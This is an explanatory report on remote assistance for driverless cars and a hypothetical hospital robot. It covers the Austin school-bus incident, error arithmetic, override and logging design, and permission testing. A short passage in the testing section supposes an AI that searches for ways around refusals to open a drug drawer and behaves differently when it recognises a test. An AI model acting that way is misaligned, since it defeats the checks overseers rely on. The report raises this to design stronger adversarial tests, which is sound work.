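At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. It was a clear morning, already light. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

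The stopped Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the Waymo. An operator in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The car's first decision was correct, but a remote operator's answer of "No" led the car to change it. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so the mistake wasn't unique to remote operators. The traffic may have made "No" seem plausible, but the NTSB gives no reason for the answer.

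Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the operator held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the operator an old picture. The NTSB didn't answer either question in its account, but it reported that the operator was in the United States. The case is therefore poor evidence in the dispute over Waymo's operators in the Philippines.

The operator in Austin answered a question rather than suggesting a path, so the software had no suggestion to refuse. The way past the bus may have been clear of other traffic, in which case a check for obstacles would have found no problem. Driving on was illegal because the bus had its signals on, which was the fact the operator had been asked about.

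### Why the second check catches less than it seems to

A human and a machine that check each other ought to make few mistakes together. Suppose that operators answer 2% of such questions wrongly, and that the car's software fails to notice a dangerous situation 5% of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) If the two kinds of failure are independent, both happen in

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 0.1% of cases. In 10,000 questions about buses with active signals, the operators would give 200 wrong answers and the car would act on ten of them.

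But the car doesn't ask about a random sample of scenes. It asks where its own judgement is weak. Suppose it misses half of the dangerous situations that it asks about. The result is then

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

or 1%, and the car acts on 100 of the 200 wrong answers. An average miss rate of 5% doesn't rule this out. If the car asks about one dangerous scene in 100, misses half of those and misses about 4.5% of the others, its average is still 5%. A company that wants to know how much protection its software gives has to measure the miss rate on the questions it sends to operators.

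The true figure may be higher, because the same dirty lens or low sun can mislead both the operator and the car. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 scenes are hard to see. Operators get 11% of these wrong and 1% of the rest, which is still 200 wrong answers. The car misses 95% of the hard scenes and 45% of the rest, which is still half overall. But it acts on about 145 wrong answers instead of 100, because both make more mistakes in the same scenes.

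A better design would weigh the operator's answer against the car's own evidence. Let *q* be the probability, before the answer arrives, that the bus has active signals, and let *e* be the chance that an operator answers wrongly in either direction. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

qe / (qe + (1 − q)(1 − e))

If *e* is 2%, an operator's "No" should lower the probability a car assigns to the signals from 50% to 2%, or from 90% to about 16%. A 16% chance is far too high to drive past children. An independent "No" from a second operator would lower it to about 0.4%. The NTSB doesn't report what probability the Austin car had assigned. But a car that treats every "No" as final ignores whatever evidence it had when it stopped.

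The formula assumes that the car's confidence matches how often it is right. If the car is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time, the calculation will keep it waiting too often. A bus normally moves off within a minute or two, so this error usually adds only a short delay.

### Anyone may stop, few may start

The hospital lets every operator use the Stop command and puts a stop button on the robot for everybody else, because a mistaken stop usually wastes only a little time, whereas a mistaken start can injure someone. A stop still has to follow the plan for the robot's location, so if someone presses the button while the robot is in a lift doorway, the robot might move a few centimetres before stopping. Everywhere else, the button cuts power to the motors immediately. The button's label explains this difference.

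Restarting the robot should be harder than stopping it. If a visitor stops it because her father's oxygen tube is caught in a wheel, the operator may see nothing wrong on the screen, so the operator can't restart it alone. An incident responder must first speak to the person who pressed the button or, if she has gone, get a member of staff to look. A change of operator doesn't cancel the stop. Some people will press the button for fun, and the hospital accepts that because visitors who feared a telling-off might hesitate to press it.

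Operators also need a way to refuse. Suppose a nurse asks the operator to send the robot through a crowded corridor, and the operator thinks that's unsafe. A supervisor who disagrees can take over the session and send the command under his own name, but he can't make the operator send it.

| Who refuses | Who may overrule it | What the robot does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The safety filter, because the robot would come too close to somebody | Nobody | Stays where it is or backs away |
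| The planning software, because it can't interpret the scene | One operator, or two if the act can't be undone | Waits clear of doors |
| A patient who doesn't want to be seen or visited | Nobody, except under the emergency rule | Turns its camera away and leaves |
| An operator who thinks a request is unsafe | A supervisor who takes over the session | Waits clear of doors |
| Anyone who presses the stop button | An incident responder, after checking with someone on site | Stands still |

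The question of who can refuse or overrule a command also arises for a whole fleet. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and that Waymo refused. He asks whether people outside the company should have a part in such decisions. In December 2025, Waymo notified the federal road safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but an incident still happened in January.

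Waymo could reply that stopping the cars would make people less safe elsewhere. In its letter, the company claims 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. On those figures, passengers who switch to ordinary cars for the morning face a higher risk. However, an average over all driving is weak evidence of how the cars perform around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record there may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. He also mentions alternatives to stopping the cars, such as putting safety drivers in them or using bus-tracking apps to stay away from the buses.

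A school district could have the power to order a narrow, temporary stop to a taxi service, but it shouldn't be able to shut the service down indefinitely. For example, if it can produce camera footage of a violation, it might ban driverless cars for two weeks from streets where a bus is loading. The regulator would then extend or lift the ban. The company could argue its case to the regulator, but it couldn't overrule the district by itself.

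### Second opinions for acts that can't be undone

A second opinion takes time, so it makes sense to require one only where a mistake is permanent. A robot can reverse a wrong turn without one. Permanent mistakes include giving a patient the wrong drug, sending a video to a stranger, and passing a school bus when a child runs out.

The second operator should answer without seeing the first operator's answer. If two operators are each wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04% of cases. If the second is wrong half the time when the first is, perhaps because both have the same blurred picture, both are wrong in 1% of cases, which is only half the error rate of a single operator. Giving the second operator a newer picture or a different camera would help.

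Requiring two people to agree also causes more waiting. If each operator wrongly reports active signals 3% of the time when the lights are off, the car will wait needlessly in about 6% of such cases. A needless wait is acceptable beside a parked bus, but not in surgery when a patient is bleeding. Where delay can also do permanent harm, one qualified person should be able to act alone.

### Overrides that expire

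Some refusals have to be overruled in an emergency. Suppose the woman in her eighties has made her bathroom off-limits to remote operators, and one evening the robot's microphone picks up a crash and a cry from behind the door. Respecting her refusal might leave her on the floor all night. But an operator who could lift the limit by typing "emergency" could look into the bathroom whenever they liked.

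The rule should therefore depend on something the operator can't produce alone. When the woman sets up the robot, she agrees that a loud fall or a call for help can start the procedure. The robot asks through the door whether she is all right. If she says yes, or tells it to go away, the limit stays in place. If she doesn't answer within 20 seconds, the operator can ask a second operator to confirm the emergency. If the second operator confirms it, the robot may open the door and show the room for two minutes.

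During those two minutes the operator gets only the commands needed to find out what has happened and call for help. The safety filter stays on, so the robot still can't push the door against her if she is lying behind it. The view closes automatically after two minutes, because if operators had to end the override themselves, someone would eventually forget and leave a camera on in a bathroom. Only a supervisor can extend the view, and only once the ambulance is on its way.

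The next day, someone who wasn't involved reviews the override. The woman learns who looked, for how long and why, and can change the rule. The reviewer also counts how often operators use the override and how often they find that someone has fallen. If operators in one call centre use it 40 times a month and find only one person who had fallen, the robots are probably mistaking the sound of dropped shampoo bottles for falls, and the company should fix the sound detector before it opens any more doors.

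## Recording and reconstructing what the system did

The person who reviews a bathroom override the next day wasn't there, so she depends on what the robot recorded. A record of its movements can show that the door opened at 21:14 and that the camera then turned left, but not whether the operator or the AI turned the camera.

### Why motion doesn't show who caused it

Attribution is hardest in shared control, where the machine blends two commands into one. Suppose a home robot calculates the speed of its hand as

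u = αh + (1 − α)a

where *h* is the speed the operator asks for, *a* the speed the AI asks for, and α the operator's share of control, from 0 to 1. (The letters *h*, *a* and α had other meanings in earlier formulas.) With α at 0.5, the hand moves at 0.30 m/s and knocks a vase off a shelf.

The operator may have asked for 0.60 m/s while the AI commanded zero, or let go of the joystick while the AI commanded 0.60 m/s, or pushed at 0.90 m/s while the AI commanded 0.30 m/s in reverse. These pairs and infinitely many others produce the same motion, because there is one equation and two unknowns.

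Recording the operator's command as well helps only if the log also contains α, the weight given to that command, which some systems change during a task. If the hand moved at 0.30 m/s and the operator's command was 0.60 m/s, the AI's command was 0 m/s if α was 0.5, but 0.20 m/s if α was 0.25.

An investigator could try to calculate *a* from the logged values of *u*, *h* and α, but the result would be wrong if a safety filter had changed the blend. Suppose the AI commanded 0.80 m/s, which made the blend 0.70, and the filter cut this to 0.30. Calculating *a* from 0.30 gives *a* = 0, so the investigator would conclude that the AI had commanded the hand to stay still.

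The log therefore needs both inputs, the weight, the filter's output, any limit that changed it, and the measured motion. The measured motion can differ from the filter's output because an arm may lag behind its commands, as the humanoid's did at the electrical switches. Saving these six values as four-byte numbers 50 times a second for 14 joints takes only about 60 MB an hour.

### From contributions to blame

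Even with both inputs in the log, blame does not necessarily divide in proportion to each input's share of the motion. Suppose the vase falls only if the hand hits it at more than 0.25 m/s, and α is 0.5, so the operator's and the AI's inputs count equally. If both command 0.30 m/s, the hand moves at 0.30 m/s and the vase falls. Had either commanded zero, the hand would have moved at 0.15 m/s and the vase would have stayed on the shelf, so the fall depended on both commands.

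Now suppose the operator's and the AI's commands are both 0.60 m/s. If either had been zero, the hand would still have moved at 0.30 m/s and the vase would still have fallen. Neither command made the difference alone, but together they broke the vase. The operator and the AI have equal shares in this case and the previous one, so a percentage can't distinguish the two cases. An investigator has to recalculate the motion without the operator's command, without the AI's, and without either. Even that assumes that changing one command wouldn't have changed the other, which is doubtful if the AI predicts the operator's target from her joystick movements.

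Senator Markey asked companies to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a causal or contributory role. Some of those that answered took a simpler view of causation. Interiano replied for Aurora that its operators only give advice and the truck stays in control. May Mobility answered that its software implements the driving decisions, and pointed to the federal crash data. Only Motional stated outright that it had no such event.

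The first two answers identify only who carried out the manoeuvre. The Waymo car in Austin was also driving itself when it acted on an operator's wrong answer.

Blame depends on more than causation. An operator is more open to criticism if she had five seconds and a clear picture than if she had half a second and a blurred one. Her employer may share the blame if it set a handling-time target too short for a second look. Waymo treats a mistake as the operator's problem by decertifying her instantly. Aurora says it investigates how an error occurred and may change its tools or processes as a result. Both responses can be right in the same case. An operator who misreads a dark picture may need retraining, but her replacement will probably misread it too unless somebody fixes the camera.

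### Clocks, pictures, versions and habits

A log can contain every command and still show events in the wrong order. Suppose the operator's station timestamps her commands, the robot timestamps the handover to the AI, and the station's clock runs 0.3 s ahead of the robot's. If she sends her last command 0.1 s before the handover, the log places it 0.2 s after, so she appears to have steered the robot when the AI was already in control.

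The two computers can estimate the difference between their clocks by exchanging messages. The station notes when it sends a message and when the reply arrives, and assumes the robot read its clock halfway between those times. If the message takes longer in one direction than in the other, the estimate is wrong by half the difference. With Motional's delays, which differ by 220 ms, the error would be 110 ms. It is safer for the station to number commands as it sends them and for the robot to number them as they arrive, with both recording which session each command belongs to. The order then doesn't depend on the clocks.

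A remote operator's advice is hard to judge without a record of what the operator saw. If she reports that a bus has no active signals, the log has to include the image on her screen, when the camera took it and when it appeared there. Otherwise nobody can tell whether she misread a good image or correctly described an old one. The car's own recording is not enough, because it may be sharper than the compressed video she saw.

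A large company can afford to keep those pictures. At 3 Mbit/s, the minimum Neumeier lists for remote driving, an hour of video takes up 1.35 GB. If all of Waymo's 70 or so operators on duty watched such video around the clock, saving it would take about 2.3 TB a day.

It may also be impossible to rerun the AI later to find out why it acted. Waymo validates its system in every software release cycle, so the release running during an investigation may not be the one that ran during the incident. A version number isn't enough to rerun the old software, because the investigator also needs the program itself, its settings, the sensor data and any random numbers it used. If the AI is a hosted language model, the supplier may have withdrawn that version. The robot should therefore save what the AI proposed at the time, so that nobody has to reproduce it.

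The hardest gap to close in the record is whether the operator was paying attention. An operator who has approved 400 sound plans in a row may approve the next one without looking, and the entry will read "approved" either way. Recording how long the plan was on the screen helps a little, because nobody can read a plan in 0.3 s, but a delay of three seconds doesn't prove that the operator read it. Careless approvals can also do lasting damage. Motional says that path plans its operators have reviewed can become training data, so a bad plan approved without a proper check could train the software to treat it as a good one.

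### One entry from the hospital robot

Suppose robot 12 is bringing Amira Khan's codeine to ward 6. It stops with its back half in the doorway because a trolley is in front of it. The trolley leaves, but the robot's software can't confirm that the way is clear, so it requests help. An AI on the operator's screen suggests a nudge forward, and the operator accepts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | Entry 88,214, with a check code calculated from entry 88,213 |
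| Errand | Amira Khan, nurse, one packet of codeine for bed 14, token valid until 14:40 |
| Robot's request | 14:22:01.3, way ahead uncertain |
| Software | Planner 4.2.1, map 317, permission rules 58 |
| Operator | Account 31, certified operator, station 5, session 507 |
| Picture | Front camera, taken at 14:22:05.9, on screen at 14:22:06.2, copy saved |
| AI's suggestion | Nudge forward 0.5 m at 0.2 m/s |
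| Operator's command | Suggestion accepted unchanged at 14:22:08.1 |
| Permission | Allowed by C, D, R and P, first of three nudges in ten minutes |
| Change | Speed reduced to 0.15 m/s by the ward's limit |
| Result | Moved 0.31 m from 14:22:08.5 to 14:22:10.6, then stopped for a person 0.4 m ahead, bumper not pressed |

That afternoon a visitor complains that the robot drove at her. The manager can start by checking the log for who asked for the movement. Khan asked for the delivery, the AI proposed this nudge, and the operator using account 31 ordered it. If the log had only the operator's name, the manager couldn't tell from it that the AI had proposed the nudge.

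The operator was allowed to send the command because she had the right class and an open session, and the robot had nudges left. The version number of the permission rules matters because the hospital may change the rules before anyone investigates.

The software reduced the speed but not the distance. The robot then stopped early, and since its bumper wasn't pressed, it probably didn't touch the visitor. The saved picture shows an empty floor, so she must have either walked into the robot's path during the roughly four and a half seconds between the picture and the stop or stood outside the camera's view.

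The manager still doesn't know how carefully the operator looked. The operator accepted the suggestion 1.9 s after the picture appeared, which is enough time to see that a floor is empty but not to search a crowded one.

The robot also logs each command it refuses. Otherwise someone could try the drawer of every robot in the building and leave no trace until one opened. If the connection drops, the robot stores its log entries and sends them later.

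The check codes make tampering easier to detect. Each is a short number calculated from the previous entry, including that entry's code, so changing one entry makes all later codes wrong. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate them, so the hospital sends the newest code to an outside auditor every hour. A rewritten log will not match the auditor's copy.

### What the companies keep

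The seven companies described their records to the senator in much less detail.

| Company | Records it describes | Reviews it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Each session from the moment an operator opens the tool, linked to a unique user identity | Reviews to improve the product, and a safety analysis if a truck crashes while a session is active |
| May Mobility | Every operator proposal in the vehicle's log, login attempts and screen recordings of shifts | Tickets for particular events, regular database searches, and a risk assessment after an incident |
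| Motional | Remote interactions | Safety analysis, including incident investigations |
| Nuro | Detailed logs of remote interactions | Continuous monitoring and auditing |
| Tesla | All remote actions throughout a session | Weekly audits of selected sessions, and reviews of relevant data after crashes |
| Waymo | Every interaction between an operator and a car | Regular audits, and collection of photos, police reports and sensor logs after a crash |
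| Zoox | All operator inputs | Regular tests and audits of operators' performance |

All seven companies apparently record what the operator did. None of the letters makes clear whether the log also includes what the vehicle planned to do before the advice arrived and why it accepted that advice. In the school bus case, those two items would show whether the operator changed the car's plan or made a decision the car had not yet made. The companies also don't state how long they keep their records.

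Review rules can leave gaps. Aurora's protocol requires a safety analysis when a truck crashes with an assistance session active. If an operator gives bad advice and closes the session 20 seconds before the truck crashes, the rule as written doesn't apply, though Aurora would presumably investigate anyway. Tesla selects sessions to audit each week but doesn't disclose how many. Even if an operator's sessions are chosen, she could repeat the same mistake for several days before the audit.

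The raw stream is gone after each session, so May Mobility's investigators may depend on the screen recordings to find out what an operator saw. The company permanently deletes logs when their retention periods end. An investigator would want the relevant recordings exempted from deletion as soon as anyone reports an incident.

Waymo is the only one of the seven to describe an outside audit of its remote assistance. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD spent several months on that audit and a separate one of its safety case, the company's formal argument that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human. For remote assistance, the auditors assessed training and working practices and observed operations during a visit of several days. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC's best practice. The company's letter adds that the audit included cybersecurity and that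 the visit was to "a Remote Assistance facility", which suggests the auditors saw one of its four centres.

An audit of this kind can establish that a company has a training programme and follows it. Waymo's summary doesn't give an error rate for operators' answers, or mention a test of whether someone could reconstruct an incident from the logs. The audit also took place at least a month before the wrong answer in Austin. That error doesn't prove the auditors missed anything, since a company can follow good procedures and still make a mistake. It would also help to give auditors 50 random log entries and ask them to work out what the operator saw and answered, and what the car then did.

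### What crash reports reveal

Companies in the United States must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under the agency's Standing General Order. Zoox has further reporting duties as a condition of the exemption that lets it run its unusual vehicles. These reports are the main public evidence of what remote operators have done, but companies can keep parts of them confidential.

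Tesla used to ask the regulator to redact parts of its crash reports. In May 2026, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* described newly unredacted reports showing that remote operators had been driving when the cars hit the fence and the barricade in Austin. The first crash had happened ten months earlier. Both happened before Tesla wrote to Senator Markey on 26 March, but in that letter Tesla didn't answer his question about such events and said that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Waymo and Zoox told him that they don't ask for confidential treatment of their crash narratives.

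The unredacted accounts also make it harder to assign blame. A safety monitor was behind the wheel in both Austin crashes, and had asked for help before the fence crash. The operator steered, but the monitor may have been able to brake, and Tesla's software accepted the operator's commands. A log of each party's inputs could show whether the monitor touched the pedal and how long the operator's video was delayed. Engadget's summary of the reports includes neither detail.

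Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had filed four more crash reports by July, one of which was formally classified as a collision under a remote operator. A formal category makes such collisions easier to count than a phrase in a narrative does, but crash reports still don't show how often remote operators intervene.

### Seven refusals

Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies how many assistance sessions there are per mile or per trip, and how many of them change the vehicle's plan. According to his office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often sessions occur.

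Their reasons differ. May Mobility argued that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that without a standard definition the companies' numbers aren't comparable and could mislead. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material", because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an operator answers. It also said the figures would give competitors insight into its engineering progress. Tesla also cited trade secrets. Nuro wrote that operational details could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or disclose confidential information. Interiano said only that the frequency varies and that Aurora is confident in its procedures. Motional and Zoox described how their assistance works but gave no rate.

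The senator's staff replied that the refusals hide the vehicles' "true level of autonomy" from lawmakers, regulators and the public. They found Tesla's silence especially concerning because its operators can drive the cars and they think the company has misled customers with names such as "Full Self-Driving". In his office's statement accompanying the report, Senator Edward J. Markey said it is time the companies were "honest about their technology's reliance on human help". Futurism quotes Missy Cummings as saying the numbers would show "how far away truly autonomous vehicles are".

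May Mobility's objection is the best of these reasons. A cautious car that requests help with every plastic bag may be safer than one that rarely requests it, so a simple ranking would reward the wrong design. But that is a reason to publish the definitions along with the numbers. The commercial argument is weaker for Waymo, which has already disclosed enough to calculate an upper limit on the help its cars receive. About 70 operators on duty at all hours supply 11,760 hours a week for more than 4 million miles of driving, or at most about 10.6 seconds of staff time per mile, including time spent waiting for requests.

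Estimating the number of interventions from staff time takes guesswork. If operators are busy half the time and each request takes 20 seconds, they handle a request about every 4 miles. If they are busy a tenth of the time and each request takes 30 seconds, they handle one about every 28 miles. The real figure could easily lie outside this range. Frequency alone also can't support Cummings's claim about how far away autonomy is, because some interventions, such as confirming that a car is clean, don't help it drive.

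### How definitions change the count

Companies testing automated cars in California counted interventions by their own rules. They had to report their miles and their "disengagements", in which the automated mode switched off or the safety driver intervened (Claims Journal, 2020). These drivers sat in the cars, but letting companies set their own counting rules is also a problem when interventions are remote.

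Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. The company then simulated what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, and reported only the cases in which it would have acted unsafely. It calculated that nine disengagements in 2016 prevented the car from hitting an obstacle or another road user, compared with 13 the year before. Since the cars drove 50% more miles in 2016, the rate per mile fell by about 54%.

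The Robot Report lists 21 disengagements for Waymo over 628,839 miles in 2020, or one every 29,945 miles, compared with one every 13,219 miles in 2019. These figures don't show that the cars rarely needed help if most takeovers were never counted. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* points out that each team defined a reportable disengagement differently, and calls comparisons of the numbers almost meaningless. Waymo and Cruise themselves said the reports were misleading.

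Counting only dangerous disengagements is reasonable if the aim is to measure danger. It excludes cases such as a driver taking over to let an ambulance pass when the car would have managed by itself. But the result depends on the company's simulator. If a simulated cyclist always brakes in time, the car's mistake isn't counted. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, told IEEE Spectrum that he would also want to know whether Waymo's system could have reached a minimal risk condition by itself when it initiated a disengagement.

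Remote assistance makes it even less clear what to count. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission about a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo repeated an earlier objection to the commission's definition of a "stoppage event". The company said that nobody can always be certain a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews each stop. A car may get an answer just as the traffic clears, when it would have driven on anyway. The objection is fair, but reviewing a random sample of stops would be enough to estimate how often this happens.

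Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles and sends 1,000 requests to remote operators. The cars resolve 800 of them before anyone replies, and operators answer the other 200. Of those answers, 60 change a car's plan, and three of the 60 prevent something unsafe. The company could truthfully report 1,000, 200, 60 or three interventions. A regulator could require all four numbers, with fixed definitions, and separate counts for questions, approvals, suggested paths and direct control. That would considerably weaken May Mobility's complaint about comparability.

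### Records and privacy

A log used to settle disputes about a machine also contains a lot of information about the people around it. The hospital's entry reveals that the patient in bed 14 takes codeine. In a home, a year of entries would show when the residents sleep, who visits them, and how often one of them falls.

Tesla told the senator that it stores vehicle data in encrypted or de-identified form, and that the data can be accessed only after a safety-critical event, with the user's consent or when the law requires it. This rule keeps staff from browsing the data, but it needs a clear definition of a safety-critical event. For example, it should be clear whether this includes a passenger's legitimate complaint that an operator spoke to her rudely, even though the car was never in danger.

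The hospital keeps less video in the first place, saving only the 30 seconds before and after each operator command. If a robot receives 20 commands a day and the clips don't overlap, this adds up to 20 minutes, or 1.4% of the day. An accident may happen without a recent command, so a pressed bumper or stop button also saves the video. Most clips show people as outlines, which is usually enough to tell whether someone stood in the way.

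The hospital deletes clips after 30 days and commands after a year, unless somebody has reported an incident. A patient may be too ill to complain for two weeks, and nightly deletion would destroy the evidence before she could ask for it. The name behind account 31 is in a separate file, which a manager and a staff representative have to open together, and the log records that they did.

Operators also have reason to worry about being recorded. May Mobility records its operators' screens throughout their shifts, and managers also watch them at work. The hospital's managers could use the log to monitor operators too, because it includes the 1.9 seconds the operator took to accept the nudge. Operators would hurry if managers ranked them by speed, and they would wait before pressing the button if managers punished quick approvals. Either response would make the recorded time useless to an investigator.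 The hospital therefore uses individual response times only to investigate incidents.

Deleting everything would also leave operators unprotected. If a resident believes that someone watched her undress, an operator who had the camera turned off needs a record to prove that it was off. The robot can log which camera was on, who could see its video and for how long, without saving any pictures from the bedroom.

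## Testing the permissions and changing them

A log can help the hospital explain a mistake after a robot has made it, but tests can find many of the same mistakes before there are patients in the corridor.

### Counting the cases

The hospital robot has ten commands, three control modes, four zones and four classes of operator, which makes

10 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 480

combinations. Before sending any of them, a tester has to work out whether the robot should accept it. This exposes a mistake in the design. Engineers may unlock an empty drawer or nudge the robot only in the workshop, but the hospital forgot to put the workshop in a zone, so under default denial the robot can't go there. The hospital makes it part of the service tunnels. According to the tables, the robot should then accept at most 170 combinations and refuse at least 310.

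Running 480 tests on a real robot at five minutes each takes 40 hours, which is manageable. But the robot's response also depends on the connection (good, slow or intermittent), the patient's consent (given, refused or not yet requested), whether quiet hours are in force, and whether an operator or the AI chose the command. These conditions multiply the number of combinations by 36, to 17,280, and testing them all would take 60 days around the clock.

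Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that each pair of settings, such as "trainee" and "slow connection", occur in at least one test. A single test covers many pairs. Every command has to be tested in every zone, so the hospital needs at least 40 tests, and a good arrangement covers all the other pairs in the same 40. This works well if most faults depend on only one or two settings. It can miss a fault that depends on three, such as one that affects only trainees in wards during quiet hours.

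Pairwise testing works less well for refusals, because one reason for refusing can hide another. Suppose a trainee sends Drive while the robot is in assistance mode. The robot refuses because of the mode, so the tester doesn't learn whether it would refuse the trainee in the right mode. The robot should refuse 44 of the 48 combinations that include Drive, but 24 of those have both the wrong mode and the wrong class. The other 20 have only one thing wrong, so they are the ones worth running.

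The hospital tests forbidden commands one by one, each time starting from a permitted case and changing one condition. It also tests every permitted use of a command whose effect nobody can undo, such as unlocking a drawer of morphine. For routine commands like Answer and Suggest path, it samples pairs.

### Why refusals matter more

Operators soon complain when a machine wrongly refuses a command, but a command it wrongly accepts can go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for denying permission by default for this reason. A demonstration in which the robot delivers codeine on time tests almost none of the commands it should refuse.

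The tester should send forbidden commands straight to the robot, because the greyed-out button on the operator's screen would block them before they reached it. Each refusal test needs a matching test in which the permitted version of the command succeeds, because a robot with a flat battery would not carry out any command. The tester also checks that the log records the expected reason for each refusal. The stop command is an exception because the robot must never refuse it, and the hospital tests all 48 combinations for that command.

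To check whether the tests catch errors, someone can plant one in a copy of the rules, such as a line that lets trainees drive. If every test still passes, the tests are too weak.

A program can also check the rules without a robot. It can go through all 17,280 combinations in seconds and look for any account with rights to both Drive and Unlock drawer, or any case where the rules don't allow Stop. This covers every case, which physical tests can't, but it only checks the rules as written. A robot still using last month's rules could let a trainee drive even though the current ones forbid it.

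### What a clean result proves

A simple check, such as whether a trainee may drive, returns the same result every time, so repeating the test 300 times adds little. Repeating a test is more useful when results vary, as they do with sensors, networks, language models and people.

Suppose a robot breaks a limit with probability *p* in each trial. The chance of *n* trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest *p* still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

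p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Liu and colleagues' humanoid touched no wrong switch in 12 attempts, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 22%. Ruling out a rate of 1% at the same confidence takes 299 trials without a wrong touch, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

If one of the 299 trials fails, the hospital can't discard that result. It would need 473 trials in total, with no second failure, to rule out a 1% failure rate. If engineers fix the fault instead, they have changed the system, so the trials have to start again from zero.

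Even a 1% failure rate can be too high. If people send the robots ten forbidden commands a day, about 36 a year will get through.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers run 23 trials in each of 13 sessions, all 299 may be free of failures partly because each session used one operator and one corridor. If trials in the same session have a correlation of 0.2, the 299 trials provide only about as much information as 55 independent ones, and a failure rate of roughly 5% remains possible.

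The second assumption fails when the operator is tired. Suppose an operator approves 0.5% of unsafe plans during the first six hours of a shift and 4% during the last two. If unsafe plans arrive at a steady rate, the average over the shift is about 1.4%, but a test held every morning would measure 0.5%. The hospital should therefore run some trials at the end of night shifts.

Random trials are even less reliable as evidence about an AI that adapts. If only one of the 17,280 combinations wrongly opens the drawer, 299 random trials have less than a 2% chance of including it, but an AI that tries another route after each refusal might find it in an afternoon. The AI may also behave differently when it identifies a situation as a test. The hospital therefore can't treat a low failure rate on ordinary errands as evidence that the rules will stop an AI that searches for ways around them. For testing,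 it can replace the AI with a program written to send forbidden commands, and pay outside testers to find routes the program missed.

### Testing several parts at once

Many faults appear only when two things happen together, so testers have to cause these coincidences on purpose.

| Test | What the tester does | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Handover during a command | Transfers the robot from a responder to a trainee when it is 4 m along a 10 m path, then blocks the path | The old path lapses, and the robot refuses any new one over 5 m |
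| Revocation during a session | Withdraws a responder's right to drive while the robot is moving at 0.3 m/s | The robot stops within about 1.6 m, allowing for a five-second pass and braking |
| Lost connection at a boundary | Cuts the link when the robot's front half is in a ward and its back half in a corridor | The robot clears the doorway and waits beside the wall |
| Two operators at once | Has two stations send the last permitted nudge at the same moment | The robot moves once and logs one refusal |

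The boundary test also shows that nobody had decided what a robot should do if it loses its connection while partly in a public corridor and partly in a ward. In a corridor it drives to the nearest bay, but in a ward it stops beside the wall. The hospital chooses the ward's rule, because a robot without a connection shouldn't drive further than it must.

Timing matters in all four tests. A late steering command from the old session may do no harm after two seconds but get through after a tenth of a second, while the robot is still switching sessions. In simulation, testers can cut the link once per run, a tenth of a second later each time, which takes 100 runs to cover a ten-second crossing. They then repeat the worst few runs on a real robot.

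### Putting the evidence in a safety case

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to describe a safety case, which connects each claim about a system to the evidence for it. The safety case must cover failures of parts, situations the design can't handle even when every part works, AI, cybersecurity and daily operation. For driverless vehicles, the company must also describe its backups for a lost or degraded connection and its staff's duties when a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition.

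The rules also require at least 50,000 miles of testing on public roads for most vehicles. By the same formula, a system that drove 50,000 miles without entering a closed lane could still enter one every 16,700 miles. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so at that rate its cars would enter closed lanes about 240 times a week. The minimum mileage can expose an obviously bad system, but most of the evidence of safety has to come from the rest of the safety case.

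One claim in the hospital's safety case is that nobody can both drive a robot and unlock its drawer. The evidence is the program's check of the rules, the refusal tests and the regular comparison of people's rights with their jobs. All three assume that each person has only one account. If the safety case lists that assumption, whoever later gives a night manager a second account may notice that the evidence no longer holds.

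### Which changes reopen the tests

The California DMV requires a company to apply to amend its permit before it changes the automation level or operating hours, adds a road type, area or vehicle model, or removes a restriction, such as one on bad weather. The application needs an updated safety case and, for most vehicles, 25,000 test miles. New driving software isn't on the list, but the department may immediately suspend a permit if a company deploys undisclosed automated functions.

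A company needs an amendment to raise the speed only if the increase is more than 15 mph. Under that rule alone, it could go from 35 to 50 mph without one, even though braking distance would double. A company that follows the rule may therefore still need its own test for smaller increases.

At the hospital, a fifth operator class or a fifth zone adds 120 combinations to the original 480. The Collect command adds 48, but testing only those would miss its main danger, which is that the robot can now fetch drugs from the pharmacy and the old Unlock drawer command can then release them. Testers also have to try sequences that combine a new command with the existing ones.

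A new language model adds no combinations, but the 299 clean trials no longer count because they tested the old one. The tests of the dispensing machine are still valid because its program hasn't changed. This is a practical reason to keep the checks separate from the AI, since the hospital can replace the model without repeating every test. Automatic refusal tests take little effort to repeat after every update anyway.

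### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how much harm an undiscovered fault can do. The California DMV requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to carry the public commercially. ABC7 Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025) reports that Waymo also opened its freeway service to only selected riders at first.

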